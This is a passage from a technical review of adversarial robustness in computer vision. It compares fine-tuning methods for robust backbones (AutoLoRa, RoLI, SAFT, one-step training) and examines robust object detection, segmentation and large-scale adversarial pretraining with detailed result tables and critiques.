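$$\lambda_1=1-a,\qquad \lambda_2=6a .$$

When the branch classifies 20% of the images correctly, the weights of the three terms are 0.8, 0.2 and 1.2. At 90%, they are 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4. Training therefore focuses on clean images until the branch is a good teacher, then shifts to attacked images.

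The learning rate starts at 0.01 and follows a rule adapted from AutoAttack's step size. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the rate if robust accuracy on held-out images has improved in too few recent epochs, or if neither the rate nor the best accuracy has changed since the previous checkpoint. It then continues from the best weights so far. (The printed formula counts epochs in which accuracy fell, and would halve the rate at almost every checkpoint. AutoAttack's rule counts improvements, so this is probably a slip.)

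Xu and colleagues compared AutoLoRa with plain TRADES fine-tuning and with TWINS, using the same robust backbones pretrained at 4/255. These are the clean / AutoAttack accuracies for ResNet-50:

| Dataset | TRADES | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3 / 51.7 | 86.5 / 51.7 | 86.9 / 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.3 / 28.3 | 65.5 / 28.4 | 66.2 / 29.5 |
| DTD | 53.0 / 23.4 | 54.2 / 23.9 | 53.4 / 25.6 |
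| Stanford Dogs | 62.7 / 12.7 | 63.6 / 14.4 | 62.3 / 17.4 |
| CUB | 57.3 / 23.1 | 63.6 / 23.7 | 62.8 / 24.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 66.8 / 42.2 | 69.4 / 42.3 | 69.9 / 42.6 |
| **Mean** | **64.9 / 30.2** | **67.1 / 30.7** | **66.9 / 31.9** |

AutoLoRa has the highest robust accuracy on all six datasets with both ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. It beats TWINS by an average of 1.2 points on each network, with about the same clean accuracy for ResNet-50. Xu and colleagues ran each experiment three times and found the differences statistically significant, so the gain is small but fairly reliable. For every method, they chose the epoch with the best robust accuracy on the test images, which makes all the robust accuracies slightly too high.

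It is less clear whether separating the gradients causes the gain. AutoLoRa also adds a cross-entropy term for attacked images, which TRADES lacks, and changes the loss weights during training. The ablations vary the rank of the branch, the pretraining budget and the schedules, but don't remove the branch while keeping everything else the same.

The learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to be the cause. When Xu and colleagues added it to TWINS, robust accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly on the four datasets they tested. The schedule is mainly useful because developers don't have to search for good settings on every new task.

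The choice of backbone can matter much more than the fine-tuning method. On DTD, AutoLoRa reached 9.6% robust accuracy under PGD from a standard ResNet-18 and 27.3% from one adversarially pretrained at 4/255. Plain TRADES fine-tuning of the robust backbone reached 23.5%, far above AutoLoRa with the standard backbone.

Raising the perturbation budget in pretraining from 4/255 to 8/255 added 0.3 to 2.0 points across the three methods on CIFAR-100 and DTD. This gives some direct support, at least for full fine-tuning, to the rule that pretraining should use attacks no weaker than those expected.

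### RoLI: training the head first

Adversarial fine-tuning usually starts with a randomly initialized head. The first updates then fit the backbone to this untrained head, which can damage good features. Hua and colleagues avoid this with robust linear initialization (RoLI), which builds on their finding that linear probing preserves inherited robustness well.

1. Freeze the robust backbone and train a linear head adversarially on the new task.
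2. Keep this head and add any new modules, such as adapters, in a way that leaves the network's predictions unchanged.
3. Continue adversarial training, now updating the chosen backbone weights or modules as well as the head.

Hua and colleagues describe starting both of LoRA's small matrices at zero. This would prevent LoRA from learning, because the gradient of each matrix is proportional to the other. LoRA did learn on CIFAR-10, so their code presumably differs from the description. They didn't use RoLI with visual prompts, because even prompts made of zeros change the output of an attention layer.

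They tested RoLI on a robust Swin-B and five datasets. The cells give clean / robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD:

| Dataset | Linear head only | Full fine-tuning, random head | Full fine-tuning, RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 76.25 / 37.38 |
| Caltech-256 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
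| CUB | 69.88 / 24.56 | 70.83 / 31.55 | 74.28 / 32.03 |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.55 / 45.45 | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.57 |
| **Mean** | **79.01 / 37.45** | **76.28 / 40.04** | **84.01 / 46.25** |

With full fine-tuning, RoLI raises average clean accuracy by 7.7 points and average robust accuracy by 6.2. It improves both on every dataset, but Stanford Dogs accounts for two thirds of each average gain. Without that dataset, the average gains are 3.2 and 2.6 points.

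On Stanford Dogs, RoLI is effectively linear probing. The two methods have the same clean accuracy and the same AutoAttack accuracy at both 4/255 and 8/255, and their PGD accuracies differ by 0.12 points. RoLI's second stage used a very small learning rate and early stopping, and evidently changed almost nothing. Since the dog photographs come from ImageNet, an unchanged backbone has an unusual advantage on this dataset.

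A fairer baseline is the better of the two simple methods on each dataset, which a developer could choose using held-out images. This baseline averages 82.3% clean and 45.2% robust accuracy, so RoLI's advantage over it is about 1.7 and 1.0 points, respectively. The clearest improvement is on Caltech-256, where RoLI reaches 70.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 65.7% for linear probing and 62.6% for full fine-tuning from a random head.

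RoLI helps much less when fine-tuning changes only a few weights. These are the changes in robust accuracy under PGD, in points, from replacing the random head:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB | Stanford Dogs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.7 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 6.2 |
| Adapters | 0.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −1.5 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| LoRA | 1.7 | 0.4 | 4.3 | −2.9 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
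| Bias terms | 1.5 | −1.6 | 2.1 | −4.2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Averaged over the four methods, RoLI adds 3.88 points of clean accuracy and 2.44 points of robust accuracy. (The caption of the paper's main results table swaps these two numbers.) Excluding Stanford Dogs, the average gain in robust accuracy is only 0.7 points. RoLI makes all three parameter-efficient methods less robust on CUB. Their apparent gains on Caltech-256 again come mostly from linear probing, since all three end within 0.2 points of its clean and robust accuracy.

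Hua and colleagues also searched a wider range of learning rates for RoLI, including values ten times smaller than those available to the random-head runs. The best rates fell below the random-head range only on Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs. Small rates suit a network that already has a good head, so the wider search isn't necessarily unfair, but it means the runs differ in more than their initialization.

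A separate learning rate for the backbone might bring some of RoLI's benefit without an extra training stage. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tunes the backbone and head with separate rates, whereas Hua and colleagues use one rate for both. No one seems to have compared separate rates with RoLI.

RoLI roughly doubles the compute needed for adversarial fine-tuning, since both stages need attacks. Training the initial head on clean images takes much less compute, and with full fine-tuning on Caltech-256 it still raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 52.9%, compared with 55.4% for RoLI. On CIFAR-10, the clean-trained head made almost no difference to robustness.

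### Why the published ranking is misleading

Hua and colleagues present RoLI as more robust than TWINS and AutoLoRa. Its average robust accuracy under PGD is 46.3%, compared with 36.4% for TWINS and 39.3% for AutoLoRa. But they copied the TWINS and AutoLoRa figures from the original papers, which used ResNet-50, while RoLI used the much larger Swin-B. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning of the same Swin-B with a randomly initialized head reaches 40.0%, higher than both ResNet-50 results, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is best.

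Testing all three on a robust ResNet-50 would be straightforward, but moving TWINS to Swin is harder. Liu and colleagues suggest extending it to layer normalisation, which transformers use, because their argument about gradient size also applies there. However, layer normalisation computes its statistics separately for each image, so a frozen network would have no pretraining statistics to preserve.

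AutoLoRa and RoLI address different problems and could be combined, with RoLI supplying the head and AutoLoRa the loss. None of the three papers tests this combination.

### Changing only a few weights

Two more recent methods start from standard backbones instead. Ngnawé and colleagues' attack schedule helps these backbones learn, but it lowered robust accuracy when applied to a robust backbone. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) train only the weights that respond most strongly to attacks.

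The SAFT method runs one epoch of adversarial training and records the average size of each weight's gradient. It then updates only the 5% or so of weights with the largest gradients and leaves the rest at their pretrained values. On CIFAR-10 with a standard ViT-B, SAFT reached 82.6% clean accuracy and 41.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Full fine-tuning reached 85.0% and 41.2%, and LoRA reached 79.5% and 38.6%. SAFT saves memory but not time, because it still computes every gradient.

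Robust accuracy depends on which weights are selected. Choosing the same number of weights by their gradients on clean images gave 25.4% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.4% for SAFT. The best set also changes during training, and by epoch 10 nearly half of the weights with the largest gradients were not among those SAFT had selected.

The backbones in these experiments had 0% robust accuracy before fine-tuning, so SAFT had no robustness to preserve. SAFT would leave 95% of a robust backbone's weights unchanged, but the 5% it changes may be the ones that most need protection. In an adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B, setting the 5% of weights with the largest gradients to zero reduced robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%.

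### Cheaper attacks during fine-tuning

All of these methods still spend compute on multi-step attacks. Zhao and Bagchi asked whether the one-step fast gradient sign method could replace seven-step PGD. They used Swin-B and ViT-B backbones adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, so their results don't show whether one-step training would be safe when starting from a standard backbone.

Fully fine-tuning the Swin on Caltech-256 took 2.3 hours with clean images and 13.5 hours with seven-step PGD. Training only the head took 0.7 and 12.0 hours, respectively. One-step training should be about four times as fast as seven-step PGD because each update needs two passes through the network instead of eight, and Zhao and Bagchi measured almost exactly that speedup.

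One-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. This happened when Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch at 8/255. When they fine-tuned the robust Swin at 8/255, training remained stable with every method they tried. The largest perturbation at which training stayed stable depended on how much of the network they updated. Full fine-tuning began to overfit at 12/255, but adapters were stable up to 12/255, bias tuning up to 16/255 and linear probing up to 32/255.

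They suggest that restricting the changes to the features prevents this failure. Two common safeguards, random starting points and a penalty that aligns gradients, did not improve robust accuracy on Caltech-256, and the penalty increased training time by 51%.

The table gives average clean / robust accuracy under ten-step PGD for the Swin on Caltech-256, Stanford Dogs, Flowers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

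| Weights trained | Seven-step attacks in training | One-step attacks in training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.1 / 43.9 | 78.1 / 42.9 |
| Linear head | 81.6 / 37.8 | 82.5 / 36.4 |
| Bias terms | 83.2 / 46.5 | 84.6 / 45.1 |
| Adapters | 83.7 / 48.0 | 85.3 / 46.3 |

Compared with seven-step training, one-step training lowers robust accuracy by 1.4 points on average and raises clean accuracy by 1.2. At 4/255, both differences are about 0.4 points. The robustness holds under AutoAttack. At 8/255, one-step and seven-step training gave average robust accuracies of 25.9% and 26.4% on Stanford Dogs, and 41.1% and 41.5% on Flowers.

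Which weights are trained matters more here than the number of attack steps. Training adapters with a one-step attack beats full fine-tuning with a seven-step attack by 2.4 points in robust accuracy and 8.1 in clean accuracy. Without Stanford Dogs, the leads shrink to 0.4 and 4.8 points. On Caltech-256, the adapters took 3.3 hours to train, about a quarter of the time for full fine-tuning.

Zhao and Bagchi also tested RoLI with full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs. Using one-step attacks in both stages cut training from 12.5 hours to 3 and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 36.6% to 35.3%. RoLI was again far better than full fine-tuning from a random head, which reached 24.5% with seven-step attacks, but it did no better than adapters (36.8%) or bias tuning (37.2%) from a random head. At 4/255, linear probing alone beat RoLI in clean accuracy (91.5% against 89.4%) and robust accuracy (69.0%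 against 64.6%), so the second stage made the network worse.

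## Do robust backbones help object detection and segmentation?

Robust backbones make detectors and segmentation networks considerably more robust to attack when the developer also uses adversarial fine-tuning. In segmentation, they can also reduce the training needed to between a sixth and a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The evidence that they improve accuracy on clean images is weaker, and the best-known study of natural corruptions doesn't support its conclusion about adversarial pretraining.

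### How these networks use a backbone, and how AP and mIoU score them

A detector has to find every object in an image, draw a box around it and name its class. It usually takes feature maps from several depths of the backbone, because objects vary in size. Other modules then turn these maps into boxes and class scores. Faster R-CNN, for example, first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and corrects its box. Mask R-CNN also marks which pixels belong to each object, a task called instance segmentation. In semantic segmentation, a decoder assigns a class to every pixel. Developers normally fine-tune the whole network for each of these tasks.

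The scores rely on intersection over union (IoU). This is the area that a predicted region and a true region share, divided by the total area they cover together. If a predicted box of 100 × 100 pixels is 20 pixels too far to the left, it shares 8,000 pixels with the true box and the two boxes together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

Average precision (AP) counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU exceeds a threshold. For each class, it ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and measures the area under the curve of precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found). The final score is the average over classes. AP50 uses a threshold of 0.5, so the box above would count as correct. The COCO dataset's stricter AP averages the scores at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

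For semantic segmentation, mean IoU (mIoU) counts the pixels of all test images together. With TP, FP and FN for the true positives, false positives and false negatives of class s, and K for the number of classes,

$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac1K\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s}.$$

A network that labels every pixel as background can have high pixel accuracy, but its mIoU will be low. All scores below are in per cent.

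### Clean accuracy on VOC and COCO

Salman and colleagues tested object detection on PASCAL VOC (20 classes) and both detection and instance segmentation on COCO (80 classes). They used Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 backbones and fine-tuned on clean images. Robust backbones generally gave higher AP, and the best robust backbone beat the standard one on all three tasks.

The comparison again gives robust training more chances to do well. On VOC, one standard backbone was compared with twelve robust ones. On COCO, Salman and colleagues tried every budget with a short training schedule, then ran the full schedule for the standard backbone and the three robust ones with the highest AP. They averaged the final COCO results over four runs, which reduces the noise from fine-tuning but not the advantage of choosing from more backbones.

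The standard backbone was also at a disadvantage. Salman and colleagues used the detection library Detectron2 with its default settings, which its developers had tuned for the original release of ResNet-50. Their own networks came from a slightly different version that is known to do worse in Detectron2. The best robust backbones still beat the library's published results for the original ResNet-50 on two of the three tasks, but on COCO detection the original was ahead by 0.07 points of AP.

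A small perturbation budget is probably best for clean accuracy. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50s, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. Clean scores fell as the budget rose on both COCO and the 150-class semantic segmentation dataset ADE20K. Salman and colleagues found the same pattern when they classified sharp photographs.

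### Natural corruptions and the Swin comparison

Despite its title, Yamada and Otani's paper contains no adversarial attacks on detectors or segmentation networks. It measures robustness to 15 artificial versions of natural corruptions, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. The main measure is the relative drop,

$$\text{drop}=1-\frac{\text{average score on corrupted images}}{\text{score on clean images}}.$$

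Yamada and Otani compared three ResNet-50s with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size. One ResNet had standard ImageNet training. The other two had extra training on artificially altered images, using methods called ANT and DeepAug+. With frozen backbones, these were the relative drops, in per cent:

| Task | Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | Mean of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
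| COCO detection | Standard ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 29.7 |
| | ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 23.8 |
| | DeepAug+ | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 18.1 |
| | Swin-T | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 | 21.1 |
| ADE20K segmentation | Standard ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 25.7 | 30.3 |
| | ANT | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 20.0 |
| | DeepAug+ | 20.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.1 | 17.9 |
| | Swin-T | 13.6 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 16.9 |

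Robustness to corruptions evidently carries over to new tasks when the backbone stays frozen. DeepAug+ reduces the average drop by more than a third on both datasets. Swin-T does about as well without either method.

After full fine-tuning, Swin-T had the smallest drop on both tasks, although DeepAug+ was the most robust on ImageNet. Both specially trained ResNets still did better than the standard one. On CIFAR-10, however, the standard ResNet-50 had the smallest drop, so full fine-tuning had removed the benefit of the special training.

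Yamada and Otani conclude that architecture is a stronger source of transferable robustness than special training. That is plausible, since fine-tuning can overwrite weights but doesn't change the architecture. But they fine-tuned Swin-T with its own published settings and the ResNets with other defaults, so architecture isn't the only difference between them. Larger Swin models generally had smaller drops, but the largest beat the middle one only when pretrained on ImageNet-22k.

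### Does adversarial pretraining help against corruptions?

Yamada and Otani used the four adversarially trained ResNet-50s to test whether resistance to attack also helps against corruptions. On ImageNet, the network with a budget of 0.1 had the smallest relative drop. After full fine-tuning on COCO and ADE20K, the same network had the largest drop, and the networks with larger budgets had smaller ones. They take this reversal as evidence that adversarial pretraining doesn't help robustness transfer.

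The reversal supports the narrower claim that a network's robustness to corruptions on ImageNet is a poor predictor of its robustness after fine-tuning. Taken at face value, the drops on the new tasks favour strong adversarial pretraining. The four networks don't include a standard backbone, which would have been the natural baseline. The network trained with a budget of 0.1 comes close, because its ImageNet accuracy is only one point below the standard network's.

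The relative drop is also a doubtful measure of success. It can shrink simply because the clean score is lower, as happened with small learning rates in detection. Another of Yamada and Otani's experiments shows this. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained with PRIME, a third method that alters training images, and fine-tuned it with and without PRIME:

| Task | PRIME in fine-tuning | Clean score | Corrupted score | Relative drop |
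|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO detection (AP) | No | 36.4 | 28.3 | 22.3 |
| | Yes | 31.5 | 24.8 | 21.2 |
| ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | No | 40.6 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| | Yes | 40.9 | 30.6 | 25.3 |

Using PRIME during fine-tuning improved the network on ADE20K. On COCO, it made the detector worse on both clean and corrupted images, but reduced the relative drop in performance between them.

The same could be true of large adversarial budgets, which lower both the clean score and the relative drop. For example, if a larger budget cuts the clean score by a tenth, a 30% drop has to shrink to 22% to keep the corrupted score the same. A developer choosing a backbone for bad weather should therefore compare scores on corrupted images rather than relative drops.

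### Robust detectors need a robust backbone

Earlier work on robust detectors used standard backbones and introduced attacks only during detection training. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, first tested how robust these detectors were on VOC, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 in ℓ∞. They ran three attacks: one on the part of the detector's loss for classes, one on the part for box positions, and one on both parts with weights that account for how often each class appears.

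Previous papers had used PGD steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. With steps a quarter of that size, AARD, a published defence, had an AP50 of 0.7% under the class attack, compared with the 41.5% reported in its original paper. An undefended detector of the same type scored 1.3%.

Li and colleagues then proposed a simple recipe:

1. Start from a robust ImageNet backbone, in most experiments the ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues.
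2. Fine-tune the whole detector adversarially with the AdamW optimizer, using a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone.
3. To save compute, use "free" adversarial training with four updates on each batch, and reduce the number of epochs to match.

With Faster R-CNN on VOC, the recipe raised AP50 from 58.5% to 69.7% on clean images, from 19.0% to 32.2% under the class attack, and from 40.3% to 51.8% under the box attack. Standard training gave 80.4% on clean images but almost zero under attack.

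Because the recipe changes the optimizer and learning rate as well as the backbone, the backbone may not account for the whole gain. Li and colleagues also varied these parts separately. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN after adversarial fine-tuning:

| Starting backbone | Optimizer | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Class attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | SGD | Full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
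| Standard | AdamW | Full | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Standard, then clean training on VOC | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Standard, then clean training on VOC | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | SGD | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Robust | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

With SGD at the full learning rate, the robust backbone leads by 10 points under attack, even over a standard backbone that had extra training on VOC. With AdamW at the full rate, it leads that backbone by only about one point. Even adversarial fine-tuning can apparently erase the benefit of robust pretraining if it changes the backbone too quickly.

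The exact learning rate matters little as long as it is low. AP50 under the class attack stayed between 30.8% and 32.2% at rates from a hundredth to a tenth of the full rate, but fell to 28.5% at a fifth. Freezing the backbone lowers AP50 under attack by only about two points. Li and colleagues didn't try low rates with a standard backbone, but they would probably work poorly because a standard backbone has to learn its robustness during fine-tuning.

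The recipe takes about as much compute as standard detector training. Training with ten-step PGD took about ten times as long and gave nearly the same result, 32.4% under the class attack. When Li and colleagues trained with a standard backbone for up to ten times as long, robustness levelled off far below the recipe's result.

### Other detectors and better backbones

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO at 4/255 with three very different detectors. FCOS predicts boxes directly, without first proposing regions, and DN-DETR uses a transformer to predict the whole set of objects. The cells give AP50 on clean images / under the class attack:

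| Detector | Standard training | Adversarial, standard backbone | Adversarial, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

On COCO, the robust backbone adds 7 to 9 points under attack and 4 to 11 on clean images. The gain under attack is smaller than on VOC, perhaps because COCO has seven times as many training images, although the attack strength also differs. The gain also depends on the type of attack, and DN-DETR gains only 0.2 points under the box attack.

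These detectors are still far from secure. They score about 13 points lower than standard ones on clean images, and the class attack cuts that lower score nearly in half. Accuracy is worst on small objects, with an AP of only 5% to 6% on COCO's stricter scale. The attacks mainly make detectors miss objects or mistake background for objects.

A more robust backbone gives a more robust detector. Li and colleagues compared two ConvNeXt-T backbones trained with different adversarial recipes, which had 44.4% and 48.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. In all three detectors, AP50 under the class attack was 2 to 3 points higher with the more robust one. Replacing the robust ResNet-50 with this ConvNeXt-T, which is about the same size, raised this AP50 by 4 to 7 points.

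Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the rest of the detector. The results under the class attack support this, because the three detectors with a ResNet-50 differ by only 2.5 points. Under the combined attack, they differ by 5.3 points, about as much as the better backbone adds, so the rest of the detector also matters.

Moving some computation from the detection modules to the backbone improved all three detectors under the class attack, but by less than two points. Attacks transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone than between those with different ones. An attacker who knows which public backbone a system uses may therefore not need to know the rest of the system.

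One possible explanation is that small perturbations grow as they pass through a network, so suppressing them early works best. To test this, Li and colleagues took a standard ResNet-50 classifier for 100 ImageNet classes and trained half of its parameters adversarially. Training the early half gave 38.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 9.9% for the later half. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 80.6% compared with 76.2%.

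The recipe also seems to work for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. The model scored 20.6% on panoptic quality, the usual metric, under the class attack. An earlier robust model, which wasn't available for testing under the same attack, scored 15.9% under a weaker one, so the comparison probably understates the gain.

No standard test for detectors is as strong as AutoAttack, which Li and colleagues considered too slow for detectors and partly specific to classification. A stronger set of attacks might therefore lower all of these scores.

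### Attacking and training segmentation networks

An attack on a segmentation network has to change the predictions for more than 100,000 pixels at once. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) show in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that ordinary PGD does this poorly because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is largest for pixels the network already gets badly wrong. Much of the perturbation therefore goes toward making those predictions worse.

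Their attack, SEA, runs three versions of PGD with different losses:

- The Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose gradient shrinks to zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong.
- Cross-entropy on only the pixels that are still correct.
- The same masked loss, with each pixel weighted by one over the number of pixels in its class.

The last loss targets mIoU, which an attack can't minimize image by image because it depends on the whole test set. A class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly, so lowering that share for every class pushes mIoU down. Each version of the attack runs for 300 steps, starting with twice the allowed budget and shrinking it to the allowed size. SEA then combines the most damaging results.

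One robust model's mIoU on VOC at 8/255 was 41.4% under SegPGD, an earlier attack, and 34.6% under SEA. Two previously published adversarially trained models, both with standard backbones, scored zero at 4/255. All of SEA's attacks use gradients, so it could still overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients. Adversarially trained models usually don't have this problem.

To train robust models, Croce and colleagues start with a robust ImageNet backbone and a randomly initialized decoder, then train everything with PGD at 4/255. The table compares this with the same training from a standard backbone. Cells give mIoU on clean images / at 4/255 / at 8/255, all under SEA:

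| Dataset and network | Attack steps | Epochs | Standard backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ConvNeXt-T | 2 | 50 | 77.4 / 0.1 / 0.0 | 75.9 / 60.8 / 21.0 |
| | 2 | 300 | 76.3 / 59.6 / 16.6 | |
| | 5 | 50 | 73.1 / 59.0 / 28.2 | 75.2 / 64.9 / 34.6 |
| | 5 | 300 | 75.5 / 64.8 / 35.1 | |
| ADE20K, ConvNeXt-T | 2 | 128 | 36.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 34.7 / 15.1 / 1.9 |
| | 5 | 32 | | 25.2 / 13.7 / 5.0 |
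| | 5 | 128 | 26.1 / 12.8 / 3.3 | 31.7 / 17.2 / 4.9 |
| ADE20K, ViT-S | 5 | 32 | | 26.0 / 14.2 / 5.3 |
| | 5 | 128 | 26.8 / 11.1 / 3.1 | 28.7 / 14.9 / 5.3 |

With five attack steps and equal training, the robust backbone raises mIoU by 4 to 6 points under attacks of size 4/255 and by 2 to 6 points on clean images. The gains are similar for a larger ConvNeXt-S on VOC.

Adversarial training with only two attack steps can fail completely when it starts from a standard backbone, but still produces a fairly robust network when it starts from a robust one. The failure looks like catastrophic overfitting, but Croce and colleagues don't establish the cause. On VOC, training for six times as many epochs prevented the failure.

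On VOC, the robust backbone saves training time but doesn't raise the robustness that long training can reach. With five steps, 50 epochs from the robust backbone give almost the same results as 300 from the standard one, a sixfold saving. On ADE20K, 32 epochs from the robust backbone give better results under attack than 128 from the standard one, a fourfold saving, although clean mIoU is about a point lower. Croce and colleagues didn't train the standard backbone for longer on ADE20K, so it might catch up there too.

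Developers can save even more compute if they accept slightly less robustness. On VOC, training for 50 epochs with two attack steps takes about a twelfth of the compute of 300 epochs with five. Starting from a robust backbone, the shorter training reaches 60.8% mIoU at 4/255, compared with 64.8% for the 300-epoch training from a standard backbone. These figures exclude the compute for pretraining because Croce and colleagues used published backbones.

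Both groups used adversarial images during fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much robustness a detector or segmentation network would get from a robust backbone if it were fine-tuned only on clean images.

### Depth estimation and frozen general-purpose backbones

Many newer systems use one frozen backbone for several tasks, including depth estimation, which predicts how far each pixel is from the camera. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked such systems with 50 steps of PGD at 3/255 in ℓ∞. Their backbone was DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels or adversarial training. The attack reduced segmentation mIoU on VOC from 79.3% to 10.5% and raised the root-mean-square depth error on indoor images from 0.55 to 6.41.

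Belousov and colleagues' defence changes the image instead of the backbone. It rounds every colour value to one of a few levels, passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels and then blurs the image slightly. With three levels, mIoU fell from 72.1% on clean images to 64.6% under the strongest of three attacks, and depth error rose from 0.68 to 0.80. These attacks didn't take the defence into account, but Belousov and colleagues report that it also withstands an attacker who does.

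They also overstate the problem when they describe adversarial training as fundamentally incompatible with frozen backbones. A developer can train a backbone adversarially before freezing it, as with Li and colleagues' frozen ResNet-50.

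## Does the advantage persist for larger models and larger pretraining datasets?

The advantage in robustness persists. Image encoders trained adversarially on about a billion web images stay far more robust than standard ones when other systems use them frozen. It is unknown whether they still improve clean accuracy. There seems to be no published comparison that holds model size and pretraining data fixed, and the closest ones show little or no gain. Larger models and more data make standard encoders less sensitive to natural changes in images but give almost no protection against worst-case attacks.

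### Adversarial pretraining on a billion images

Salman and colleagues pretrained all their networks on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images. Developers now often start from encoders pretrained on hundreds of millions of images or more, such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, or Meta's DINOv3, which learns from unlabeled images.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* kept the 1.3 million images and improved the training recipe. Starting adversarial training from a standard ImageNet network instead of random weights raised a ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy from 64.0% to 69.4% and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 37.1% to 41.6%. Heavier data augmentation and six times as many epochs raised these figures to 72.4% and 48.6%. Starting from a standard network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k gave no further benefit.

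Replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with two ordinary convolutions also improved robustness. ℓ∞ robustness rose by only a point, but accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, which weren't used in training, rose from 38.0% to 48.4%. The paper also reports better results than earlier work after fine-tuning its models on other datasets. The architecture and training recipe changed too, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from robust pretraining.

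In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to a billion parameters on up to 1.3 billion images. Their method, AdvXL, saves compute by splitting training into two stages. The long first stage uses small images, 84 or 112 pixels wide, and one or two attack steps. A much shorter second stage uses 224-pixel-wide images and three steps. For a ViT-B, the smaller images cut total compute by 75% and lowered clean and robust accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL perturbs the images to weaken their match with the captions, then trains the image encoder to restore it.

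These are the results on ImageNet-1k, with robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255:

| Model | Pretraining data | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-1k | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-1k | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k, same training length | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k, longer training | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
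| ViT-H | ImageNet-21k, longer training | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million web images) | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion web images) | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On ImageNet-1k, the ViT-H takes more than three times the compute of the ViT-L and is barely more robust. With ImageNet-21k, it leads by about two points. Large robust models apparently need more data than ImageNet-1k to justify the extra compute, which may be one reason why robust pretraining on ImageNet-1k helped the larger networks so little in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

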